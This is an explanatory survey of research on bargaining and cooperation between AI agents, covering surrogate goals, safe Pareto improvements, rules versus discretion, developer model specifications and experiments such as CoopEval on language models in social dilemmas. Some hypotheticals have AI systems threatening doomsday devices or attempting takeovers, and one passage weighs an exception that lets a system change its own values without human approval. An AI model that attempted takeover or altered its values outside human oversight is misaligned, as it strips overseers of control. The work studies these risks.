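Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the burnt money. She also has no reason to switch threats, since both serve her equally well. Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but that would change how it treats people who don't know about the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests compensating the threatener a little instead. For example, the agent could respond to $95 of burnt money as it would to $100 of advertisements.

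Simulated conflict applies to disputes in which both sides might fight. They bargain as they otherwise would, but if bargaining fails, they accept the result of a simulated war. Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 10, A would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 2 by fighting. War gives A an expected 5 and B an expected 1. Simulating the war as a lottery with the same odds gives them an expected 7 and 3, because neither side suffers the losses of fighting. Single combat between champions is a historical precedent for replacing a war with something less destructive.

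An improvement can also remove only the worst part of a conflict. In another of the Center's examples, two AI systems, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Even if they can't agree on a share, they might agree that if the talks fail, each will attempt a takeover without the device.

This works even if the parties disagree about what is fair, because each makes the same demands as before and gives in just as often. Other ways of reducing conflict can change how much an agent demands, making it easier to exploit if it demands less and more likely to get into a fight if it demands more.

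### When each side would take part

Offering a change can be risky even if everyone would be better off once all adopted it. For example, if others learn that you would accept a simulated war instead of a real one, they might bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues look for conditions under which each player would still want to take part.

Each designer can submit a renegotiation program that contains the default program they would otherwise have submitted. When it meets another renegotiation program, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise, each does what its default would have done. For example, the two assistants could replace every failure to agree with a meeting in slot 3, so that each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

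Suppose you replace your default program with one that renegotiates. If the other program accepts the same improvement, you do at least as well as before. If it doesn't, you act as your default would have, so you lose only if the other program treats you worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain this won't happen. They consider the assumption mild because the other program has no obvious reason to punish you if you treat it the same either way.

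That may be too optimistic. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent might fear exploitation if it based its demands on detailed information about its opponent. It might instead use cruder information, such as whether the opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and demand more from those that do. The theorem also assumes that players commit independently, whereas in a commitment race each tries to influence the other by committing first. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but the Center has not finished checking this.

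### Choosing among improvements

The players also have to choose the same improvement. One principal wants every failed negotiation to become a meeting in slot 1, and the other prefers slot 2. If they insist on different improvements, they still have no agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program announce a set of results it would accept. This set can depend on the other program's set. A fixed rule then picks an efficient result from those that both accept. A program can safely offer a fallback that gives the other side no more than it would get by conceding completely. An assistant that concedes gets its principal 1, so a fallback in which each principal gets 1 gives neither side a reason to hold out.

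DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions about beliefs, each player can count on at least the payoff from its least favourite efficient outcome. This is 1 for each principal in the meeting example and 4 for each system in the 60% game, where fighting would give each −5. The guarantee is weaker when larger demands are possible, and in the 60% game it would drop to 0 if either system could claim the whole resource. They also show that players sometimes do no better than the guarantee, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

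### Inflated demands

Making conflict less damaging may tempt a party to demand more from the start. In the Demand Game, the owners tell their representatives to ignore the reduced damage, but an owner who knows about it could choose a tougher representative. Other parties will refuse to take part if they expect this.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two tests that the other party might apply to an agent. "Participation independence" requires the agent to make the same demands as it would if the other party had refused to take part. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known about the refusal before setting them. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not the other party takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known from the start that the other party would refuse. It passes the participation test and fails the foreknowledge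 test. Researchers have not settled which test the other party would need the agent to pass.

Both tests depend on what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. In a program game, the other program can work this out from the code, but a company would find it hard to prove how its neural network would otherwise have bargained. The Center wants to find out whether surrogate goals avoid this difficulty. If a designer left all bargaining to an agent with a surrogate goal, other parties might only need to check that the designer had changed the agent's goal.

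Oesterheld has also pointed out that although a safe Pareto improvement is better for everybody than a particular default, a party might do better still with some third policy, such as never giving in to threats. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to address this by building an improvement on whatever policy a player would otherwise have chosen.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

It is hard to prove that a representative has adopted different values, and harder when the people with a stake in the game make the decisions themselves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that others can check by watching what the players do.

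In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and can back its claim with its navy or just announce it. Claiming the whole seaway is strictly dominated, so by default the countries claim the disputed part and face these payoffs:

| | B announces | B sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| **A announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
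| **A sends its navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If each country expects to get nearly 5, they can't agree on a single plan, because no plan gives them more than 7 in total. They can still agree to play a "token game". Each writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The papers have no effect of their own, but the countries have promised to carry out a particular lottery over real acts for each possible pair of answers. The lotteries give these average payoffs:

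| | B writes "announce" | B writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes "announce"** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **A writes "navy"** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

The lotteries can use the dominated acts. If both countries claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. If A is the one that sends its navy two thirds of the time, A gets 5 on average and B gets 2. Each payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so the countries' incentives stay the same and neither ends up worse off. The paper's table shows −5.5 where both write "navy", but its formula gives −4, which a fair coin toss between joint control and naval war would produce on average.

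If the countries use a public source of randomness, a court can see whether each has carried out the result without anyone inspecting how they make their decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also give an efficient method for checking whether a game allows this kind of improvement. The same question is NP-complete for promises that only rule out certain acts.

### How often improvements exist

The seaway example works because the countries have acts they would never use by default. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) estimates how common such opportunities are, using 50,000 two-player games of each size from three to nine acts per player, with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. Besides the methods already described, the paper lets players in a token game promise to destroy some of their own payoff or to pay each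 other.

| Method | Games with an improvement | Only one player can gain | Players have the same favourite | Players have different favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreeing on one plan** | 7.5% | 0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| **Representatives with changed payoffs** | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| **Token game** | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| **Token game with destroyed payoffs** | 10.6% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
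| **Token game with payments** | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

Payments make improvements about five times as common in token games, but only one player can gain in most of the games with an improvement. Players also disagree more often about which improvement to choose. Changing the representatives' payoffs produces an improvement less often, but when it does, the players nearly always have the same favourite. Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so these figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how often a real negotiation would allow an improvement.

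Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose bringing in an outsider, which would work in the 60% game. The two systems promise that if their demands collide, they will split the resource evenly and each pay the outsider 10. A collision still leaves each system with −5, so each has as much reason as before to avoid one. The outsider would receive the 20 that a fight would have destroyed, so it pays the systems for this promise in advance. If the outsider expects a collision 1% of the time, the promise is worth 0.2, and each system gains 0.1. The systems must not make other commitments before the sale, because otherwise they could raise the price by making a collision more likely.

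### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a threat to harm somebody and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner pays for a listing in a directory. A model passes if it gives in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it originally gave in to the harmful threat. The experimenters sampled 20 responses to each threat.

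They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The second was to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on responses to both kinds of threat. The third, a three-step method, first asked a model whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote the threat as a harmful one and answered the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. The fourth used the same three steps but added fine-tuning for the rewriting.

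Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely. The three-step method was close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. The fresh conversation matters because if the conversation shows that the threat is harmless, the model might give in less often, and then Alice would have a reason to return to the harmful threat. The method also requires the model to rewrite the threats, and GPT-3.5 refused so often that the experimenters got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

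A surrogate goal should also leave the agent's other behaviour unchanged. An agent that really cared about burnt money might campaign against an artist who burns banknotes. To test for such side effects, the experimenters wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by slightly more than 5% when models reasoned before answering and by over 10% when they didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%.

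These results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, which could only give in or refuse. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, until they were instructed not to. The experiment also tested only the target of the threats. A surrogate goal protects someone only if the threatener learns about it, believes in it and changes its threat. The experimenters left testing this for later work.

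### Early choices that rule improvements out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier decisions could prevent this. An AI system or its developer might make a crude commitment that rules them out, or give other parties a reason to refuse them.

Timing may matter especially for surrogate goals. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, it cares about the threats its demands might provoke. If it fixes its demands first, knowing that later threats will target something it doesn't yet care about, it can demand more at no risk to itself. Other parties would then have good reason not to redirect their threats toward the surrogate goal. In a commitment race, an agent may fix its demands before anyone has thought of giving it a surrogate goal.

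The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and to show AI companies easy ways to keep the option open. It is cautious about training models to avoid commitments in general, because that could also delay the commitments that make these improvements possible. Its researchers think current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even with plenty of background material, but they have not measured this.

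A sensible safety rule can also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid the system to change its values without human approval, to keep it under control. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt such a goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human, but developers would write that exception only if they had anticipated the situation.

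## What is lost when the designer did not foresee the situation?

A developer can write exceptions into a rule only for situations it has thought of. An agent that decides at the time of acting can consider the actual situation, and may have information that its designer could not have had.

Suppose the two firms in the software project each submit a program that puts in effort if it can verify that the other will. The night before work starts, the client goes bankrupt. The programs check only each other, so both do the work, and both firms pay for software that nobody will buy. An agent free to choose when it acted could have learned of the bankruptcy and not done the work.

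When nobody else reacts to how you make a decision, waiting for free information can't lower your expected payoff, because you can always ignore what you learn and do what you had planned. A designer who fixes an agent's act in advance prevents it from using that information. If the agent's partners won't respond to its policy, the only good reason to restrict it this way is distrust of the agent itself.

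### Rules against discretion

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that when people try to predict what a government will do, a government that makes the best choice each time can do worse by its own standard than one that follows a rule. Milton Friedman had already argued for rules in 1948 because officials don't know how strongly or how soon their measures will work. Kydland and Prescott assumed officials who know both and want what society wants. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, calls the result surprising because it holds even if all households are identical, so conflict between them can't explain it.

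In one example, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. Once houses are there, its best choice is to protect them with dams. People know this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. If the government could commit to leaving the area unprotected, nobody would move in.

Their main example is inflation. To put numbers on it, suppose unemployment is 5% when prices rise as fast as people expected, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point. The government wants to minimise the square of inflation plus eight times unemployment. Its costs are then:

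| | Public expects 0% | Public expects 2% |
|---|---|---|
| **Government chooses 0%** | 40 | 48 |
| **Government chooses 2%** | 36 | 44 |

Whatever inflation the public expects, the government's loss is lowest at 2%, where it is 4 less than at 0%. The public can work this out and expects 2%, so the government ends up with a loss of 44 and unemployment stays at 5%. A government that had to keep inflation at 0% would have a loss of 40. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the dominant choice leads to a worse result, though here a single decision-maker harms itself.

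Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that keeps adjusting a tax credit for investment. In each round, the government estimated how firms invest and chose the credit that would be best if they kept investing that way. The firms then changed their behaviour, and the government started again. Whenever this process settled down, Kydland and Prescott could find a simple rule that did better, usually by a wide margin. In one run, the first two rounds helped, but the economy ended up worse off than if the government had never varied the credit. In another, the swings grew with every round. A developer that keeps retraining its agent to exploit the way other agents currently behave follows much the same procedure.

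They recommended rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one, and procedures that make the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". That exception brings back the original problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency.

### How much freedom to leave

A rule that says what to do in every emergency doesn't work if only the agent can tell whether there is one. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this problem for people who save. A saver expects that she will be tempted to spend too much, but also that she may really need the money. If others could verify her need, she could sign a contract that released the money only when she needed it. Since only she can judge her need, she can also use any exception for it when she is merely tempted.

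The simplest restriction they consider is a minimum level of saving, with complete freedom to save more. They give the conditions under which no other restriction does better, and connect the problem to older research on managers who know more than their employers but want something slightly different.

A purchasing agent illustrates this, again with invented numbers. The right amount to spend on a job is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only the agent knows it. The agent always wants to spend $20 more than that. The designer's loss is the square of the difference between what the agent spends and the right amount. The average loss is 400 with full freedom and about 833 with a fixed budget of $50. The best cap is $80, which reduces the average loss to about 293. Below the cap, the agent overspends by $20 but still spends more on jobs that warrant more. Without a cap, an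 agent with a job worth $95 would spend $115, which is more than any job could justify, so the designer gains nothing from giving the agent freedom at the top of the range.

The greater the bias, the lower the cap should be. With a bias of $50, the best cap is $50 and the agent always spends exactly that, so it has no freedom left.

A designer could also let the agent exceed a limit if it destroys something of value, which only an agent with a strong need would do. Amador and colleagues thought that such "money burning" was never needed when there are just two levels of need. *A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected this and showed that the best arrangement can require money burning even from people with the greatest need.

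These two bodies of work give separate reasons for fixing a policy, and they can support different conclusions about the same agent. In the savings model, the rule only protects the saver from her own bias, since nobody else reacts to it, so an agent that wanted exactly what its designer wants would need no restriction. In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government already wants the right thing, but a rule still helps it because the public's expectations depend on the rule. Better alignment therefore weakens the case for limiting an agent's spending, but it does not help a firm whose partners expect its agent to defect.

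### When is a fixed policy worth the risk?

A fixed policy is better only if the gain from being predictable outweighs the losses in situations the policy doesn't fit. Suppose that where a fixed conditional policy fits, it earns 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, while a free agent earns 1 because its partners expect it to defect. Where the policy doesn't fit, as with the bankrupt client, it loses 8, while the free agent earns 0. The last two figures are made up for the example.

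If the chance of a misfit is *m*, the fixed policy earns 3(1 − *m*) − 8*m*, or 3 − 11*m*, on average, and the free agent earns 1 − *m*. Fixing the policy is better only while *m* is below 20%. At 10%, the fixed policy earns 1.9 and the free agent earns 0.9. At 30%, the fixed policy loses 0.3 and the free agent earns 0.7. The threshold depends on how bad a misfit is. If the loss were 2 instead of 8, the fixed policy would be better until *m* reached 50%.

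The designer has to estimate *m*, and is most likely to leave out the situations it did not foresee. A designer who puts *m* at 5% expects 2.45 from the fixed policy and 0.95 from a free agent. If *m* is really 25%, the fixed policy earns 0.25 on average and the free agent earns 0.75.

An exit clause can help. If the policy includes a test that catches half of all misfits and lets the agent stop without loss, the threshold rises from 20% to a third. But others must be able to check the test, as they can with a court notice of bankruptcy. If the agent can declare a misfit on its own, partners will expect it to do so whenever it would gain by defecting, and the firm will get the same payoffs as with a free agent.

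Waiting for more information can also make a deal impossible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares such deals to insurance, which you can't buy after lightning has struck your house. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining an overwhelming lead through advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer an equal split of about 5,000 each. Once either country's chance of winning passes about 92%, that country will refuse an equal split.

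The parties have to make deals like this before they have had time to reflect, when they are most likely to have overlooked something. Forethought suggests expiry dates, limits on which resources a deal covers, and conditions that would void it. A designer could put similar limits on an agent's policy, but that would make it less dependable near the expiry date.

### Do updateless agents escape the trade-off?

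An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best from its earlier beliefs. Some researchers who have tried to work out the theory in detail argue that such an agent faces the same trade-off between commitment and flexibility as a designer does, even though its policy can in principle respond to anything it might learn.

Counterfactual mugging can use a fact of mathematics in place of the coin. The predictor asks for $100 if the trillionth digit of π is odd, and pays $10,000 if it is even, provided that the agent would have paid in the odd case. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit, and thinks odd and even equally likely, prefers a policy of paying because its expected value is $4,950. If the agent then calculates the digit, finds that it is odd and acts on this, it refuses to pay and so abandons the policy it preferred.

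The same digit might be useful elsewhere, for instance if a quiz host asks for it. An agent that could list both situations beforehand would use the digit in the quiz and ignore it with the predictor. If it cannot foresee where a piece of information will matter, it has to make a general guess about whether to act on it.

An AI system can lose more by committing too early when it is bargaining. In the contest where each system can bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, committing is better than staying flexible if the chance that the other commits is below 10%. A system that puts the chance at 5% after a moment's thought has a reason to commit immediately, since learning more about its opponent might lead it to back down. But if more thought would have shown it that the chance was 50%, committing was worth 0.5 to it, compared with 4.5 for staying flexible.

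Learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to use doesn't help, because the decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, including what its opponent had committed to. The opponent could take advantage of this.

Defenders of updateless choice reply that the theory never requires an agent to stay ignorant. For example, an updateless policy can be to press the red button if the light is red and the blue button if it is blue. The best policy can also specify when to learn something and when to act on it, and an agent that reacts to news as its earlier self would have wanted has no reason to avoid learning.

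The critics accept this description but think the problem remains. The agent's early beliefs still determine which information the policy uses, and no rule for choosing that information works well for all early beliefs. If the beliefs were badly wrong, the agent will stick to a bad policy. Two updateless agents with different early beliefs may also adopt policies that clash, as agents with different standards of fairness do.

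Greater intelligence may not solve this problem, because the agents whose behavior must be foreseen become more intelligent too. Getting better at Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself. But more capable agents may find better ways to coordinate, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

As a compromise, an agent could update on what it learns by reasoning but remain updateless about what it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would lose money in the version of the mugging that uses π, but supporters of the compromise accept this because they doubt that such cases are common. Critics answer that bargaining may often have this structure, and that an agent that thinks first remains exposed to opponents that commit before thinking.

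### Commitments that stay open to new ideas

Open-minded updatelessness is a proposal for agents that haven't yet thought of every possibility. The agent sticks to its policy when it gets evidence about possibilities it had already considered. When it discovers a new possibility, it estimates how probable it would have considered that possibility at the start, and then follows the policy that would have been best given those fuller beliefs.

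In counterfactual mugging, for example, seeing the coin land tails is only evidence, so the agent still pays the $100. Suppose the agent then considers for the first time the possibility that the predictor is rewarding people who refuse. If it would originally have given this a 50% chance, paying had an expected value of $2,450 and refusing had an expected value of $2,500, so it refuses.

Open-mindedness would repair some hasty commitments. An agent that had committed to demanding 60% before it had thought about commitment races could reconsider when it learned of them, unless it had already bound its successor. However, an opponent that knows the agent will reconsider has a reason to supply it with new ideas. Supporters say that if the agent has specific grounds to expect this, the proposal can require it to stop reconsidering. It is still disputed whether open-mindedness does more than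 pick out the partial commitments that look safest given what we know today.

Other researchers question whether an agent has any reason to do what it would have been good to commit to, if it never made the commitment. An agent known to keep its promises benefits because people who see this treat it better, but it gets no such benefit from acting as if it had made a promise that nobody saw. Suppose an AI system did well in training by making and keeping commitments, then enters a negotiation without announcing any. Making only a fair demand doesn't cause its opponent to do the same, and the two may reason too differently for one's choice to be evidence of the other's.

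A sensible agent might have committed itself in advance to handle all such cases well, but the sceptics reply that a commitment helps only if the agent makes it in time for others to respond. This matters most in situations the designer overlooked, because the agent will have announced no specific policy for them. A general policy covers such a situation only if the other side knows about the policy and can tell what it implies there.

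### What developers tell their models

AI companies already have to decide how much of their models' behaviour to fix in advance. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. This is mainly because Anthropic considers Claude capable enough to use its own judgement, as an experienced professional would, and thinks that judgement combined with a few well-understood rules generalises better than rules imposed without explanation. It also warns that rules often don't cover situations nobody foresaw, and that following them rigidly in those situations can defeat their purpose.

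Anthropic thinks clear rules make most sense when errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical, when the model's own judgement may not be reliable enough, and when a lack of firm commitments would give others an incentive to manipulate it. The second case is close to the savers' problem, and the third is close to Kydland and Prescott's.

The company therefore keeps a short list of "hard constraints", such as never giving serious help with a biological weapons attack. These are all bans, and when a ban doesn't fit the situation, usually only the benefit of the forbidden act is lost. A rule that requires an agent to act, for example to cooperate, can do more damage when it doesn't fit. Anthropic also wants its models not to undermine appropriate human oversight even when they are confident in their own reasoning, because training may have left them with mistaken views or harmful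 values that they can't detect.

The economic models leave out a drawback of training. According to Anthropic, teaching an AI model even a narrow rule can change its behaviour broadly. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the person it is talking to, might come to care more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs. A designer who trains an agent to always cooperate could likewise change its other behaviour unintentionally.

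OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a relatively small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level of authority. A fixed rule stops the model from helping a user make a bomb, but a user can generally set aside the default against abuse by asking the model to make fun of them. This scheme leaves much of the flexibility to developers and users, who can supply information that OpenAI lacked when it wrote the defaults.

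Telling a model to use its judgement doesn't settle how it should treat its own copies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* that Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't explicitly discuss functional decision theory. Without guidance on decision theory, two models could reason equally carefully and disagree about whether to cooperate with their copies.

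## What have experiments with people and AI models found?

Experiments with people suggest that the timing of a decision to cooperate or defect makes a difference by itself. In theory it should not when two sides meet only once and neither can see the other's policy, because a selfish designer gains 1 by choosing defection whether it decides a week beforehand or on the spot.

### People who act through machines

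De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, had participants choose whether to run a car's air conditioning, which made the occupant more comfortable but harmed the shared environment. Participants who programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance cooperated more than those who decided as if they were driving.

According to the researchers, programming makes the short-term selfish reward less prominent, so people think more about wider social goals. Participants' past experience also influenced how they programmed, and the effect appeared in a dilemma that didn't involve vehicles. The researchers' explanation is about human attention, so it may not apply to a language model, which can read the same payoffs before or during a game.

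In *Delegation to Artificial Agents Fosters Prosocial Behaviors in the Collective Risk Dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) studied a game of several rounds in which group members pay into a common pool and may all lose what they have kept if the pool falls short of a target. Some participants played for themselves, and others chose an artificial agent beforehand to play for them. Groups that delegated contributed more and reached the target more often. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, their own study of AI models playing such a game.

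Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agent works as a commitment device. Someone who has delegated their decisions to an agent can't give in to temptation halfway through the game, or stop contributing because the others seem to have let them down. The benefit of delegating was smaller in groups that mixed people with artificial agents. Participants also wrongly expected the artificial agents to contribute less than people.

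### Six models in four dilemmas

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of AI models that choose when they act. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. In the prompt, they told each model to maximise its own points, and they replaced the names of the actions with neutral labels so that a model couldn't simply recognise a famous game.

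The models played four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each pick a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus $2, and the other earns that same price minus $2.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each decide whether to contribute 1 unit. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and shares them equally, so a player gets back only half of what it puts in.
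- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to hand over another $4 while the recipient, without seeing this choice, decides whether to share the proceeds.

In each game, everyone does better if all cooperate than if everyone defects, but the only equilibrium is for all to defect. Every combination of models played three times, and each model made more than 8,000 decisions.

When the models played a game once with nothing added, all the recent ones consistently defected, most often 100% of the time. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was the only one that cooperated about half the time, though its rate was about 20% in the public goods game. This lowered its score in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it averaged 0.72 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. The other models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28. Kundu and colleagues found the same split between GPT-4o and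 newer models when their prompt didn't mention similarity.

Two earlier papers, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), reported that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. But in CoopEval, the version of Gemini that answered without reasoning and the Qwen model, which isn't a reasoning model, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. If so, switching reasoning off would not restore cooperation.

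### How a mediator and a contract work

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games but kept the same models. Two of the changes let an agent decide, when it acts, whether to be bound.

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read beforehand. Suppose the plan for the two firms is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If B's agent delegates, A's agent gets 3 by delegating too and 1 by defecting. If B's agent doesn't delegate, A's agent gets the same by delegating as by defecting, because the mediator defects for it. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better. The flexible lawyer in the divorce example offers the same deal, except that a mediator can act for both sides.

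Under a contract, an agent still chooses how to act, but the contract changes what it earns. In the earlier example, an agent that defects against a cooperator has to pay the cooperator 2. Unlike the mediator's plan, that contract makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does. In CoopEval, a contract takes effect only if every player accepts it.

Nobody could enforce such a contract in the software project, because effort there can't be observed. A mediator could work there only if it ran the agents itself, because it has to control the actions of whoever delegates to it.

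In CoopEval, the models also had to design the mediators and contracts. Each player proposed one and voted for any proposals it approved of, and the winning proposal applied to the game. The vote matters because many slightly different contracts could support cooperation, and players who signed different ones would have no deal.

The other changes were repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players met a new partner each time. One version showed a player the partner's recent games, and another also showed the recent games of the partner's past partners, and so on.

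Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can support mutual cooperation in equilibrium, provided that further rounds are likely enough in those that rely on them. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

### What the mechanisms achieved

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. 0% is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The single-game columns show the average payoffs reported by Tewolde and colleagues, converted to this scale.

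| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | All four | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, partner's games only** | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% | 32% | – |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' games** | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% | 23% | – |
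| **Mediator** | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

For the last column, the experimenters started with equal numbers of each model and simulated a population in which models that earned more than average became more common. This could represent users switching to agents that do better for them. Selection removed GPT-4o and other agents that sometimes cooperated when there was no mechanism, but it removed the agents that failed to cooperate when there was repetition, mediators or contracts. The experimenters didn't calculate this for reputation, where a model's payoff doesn't come from fixed pairings.

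Most models were good at designing mediators and contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, delegating to the proposed mediator was an equilibrium between 80% and 89% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good for a player as not contributing, whatever the others did. One good proposal was often enough, because all the players could adopt it.

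Mediators did worse than contracts in the starting population mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o's reasoning sometimes identified delegating as the best act, but the model still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". In a different game, the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation pays 5 and is already an equilibrium, these two models did worse with contracts, each averaging about 3.5, compared with at least 4.6 with mediators. Contracts may therefore be too complicated for weaker models in games where something simpler would do.

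A contract can also leave an agent worse off than if nobody cooperated, because the contract's payments are not limited to the payoffs of the original game. With contracts in the public goods game, Claude's payoff averaged 0.85, less than the 1 each player gets if nobody contributes, while Qwen's averaged 1.78. Claude's results varied widely between repetitions, so the exact figure is unreliable. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a problem that usually shrank after selection had reduced the number of defectors.

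### Why repetition worked better than reputation

A selfish agent had good reason to cooperate when the game was repeated. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains the agent 1 point immediately. If the partner then defects for three rounds, the agent loses 1 point in each, an expected loss of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 ≈ 1.95 points after allowing for the chance that the game ends first.

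The models still used this poorly in the harder games. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, before another player had given them a reason to.

They did worse when their partners changed. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, although a good record should count in a partner's favour. When the partner had defected in the previous round, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. Retaliating makes sense between two players who keep meeting, but in a population it can spread defection, because a player that punishes a defector then looks like a defector to its next partner.

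Telling the models whom their partner had been playing against lowered the gain from 32% to 23%, even though this information should have helped them distinguish punishment from exploitation. In further tests with the Prisoner's Dilemma, showing a longer history also tended to make reputation less effective. The models may handle long records badly.

This weakness matters for a designer who expects reputation to keep an agent honest. Tewolde and colleagues tested a system in which each model had to judge the records for itself. They didn't test one that labels agents "good" or "bad" by a fixed rule, which would move part of the judgement from the agent to the system's designer.

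### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

Letting an AI agent choose whether to cooperate when it acts is useful only if its choice responds to the situation. Huynh and colleagues tested for this in five models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability *p*.

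A fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round, and leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − *p*). The group therefore does better by reaching the target when *p* is above ½ and by contributing nothing when *p* is below ½. At *p* = 0 there is no danger, so contributing only loses money. Everyone contributing nothing is always an equilibrium, because one player can't fill the pool alone. When *p* is above ½, everyone contributing an equal share is also an equilibrium.

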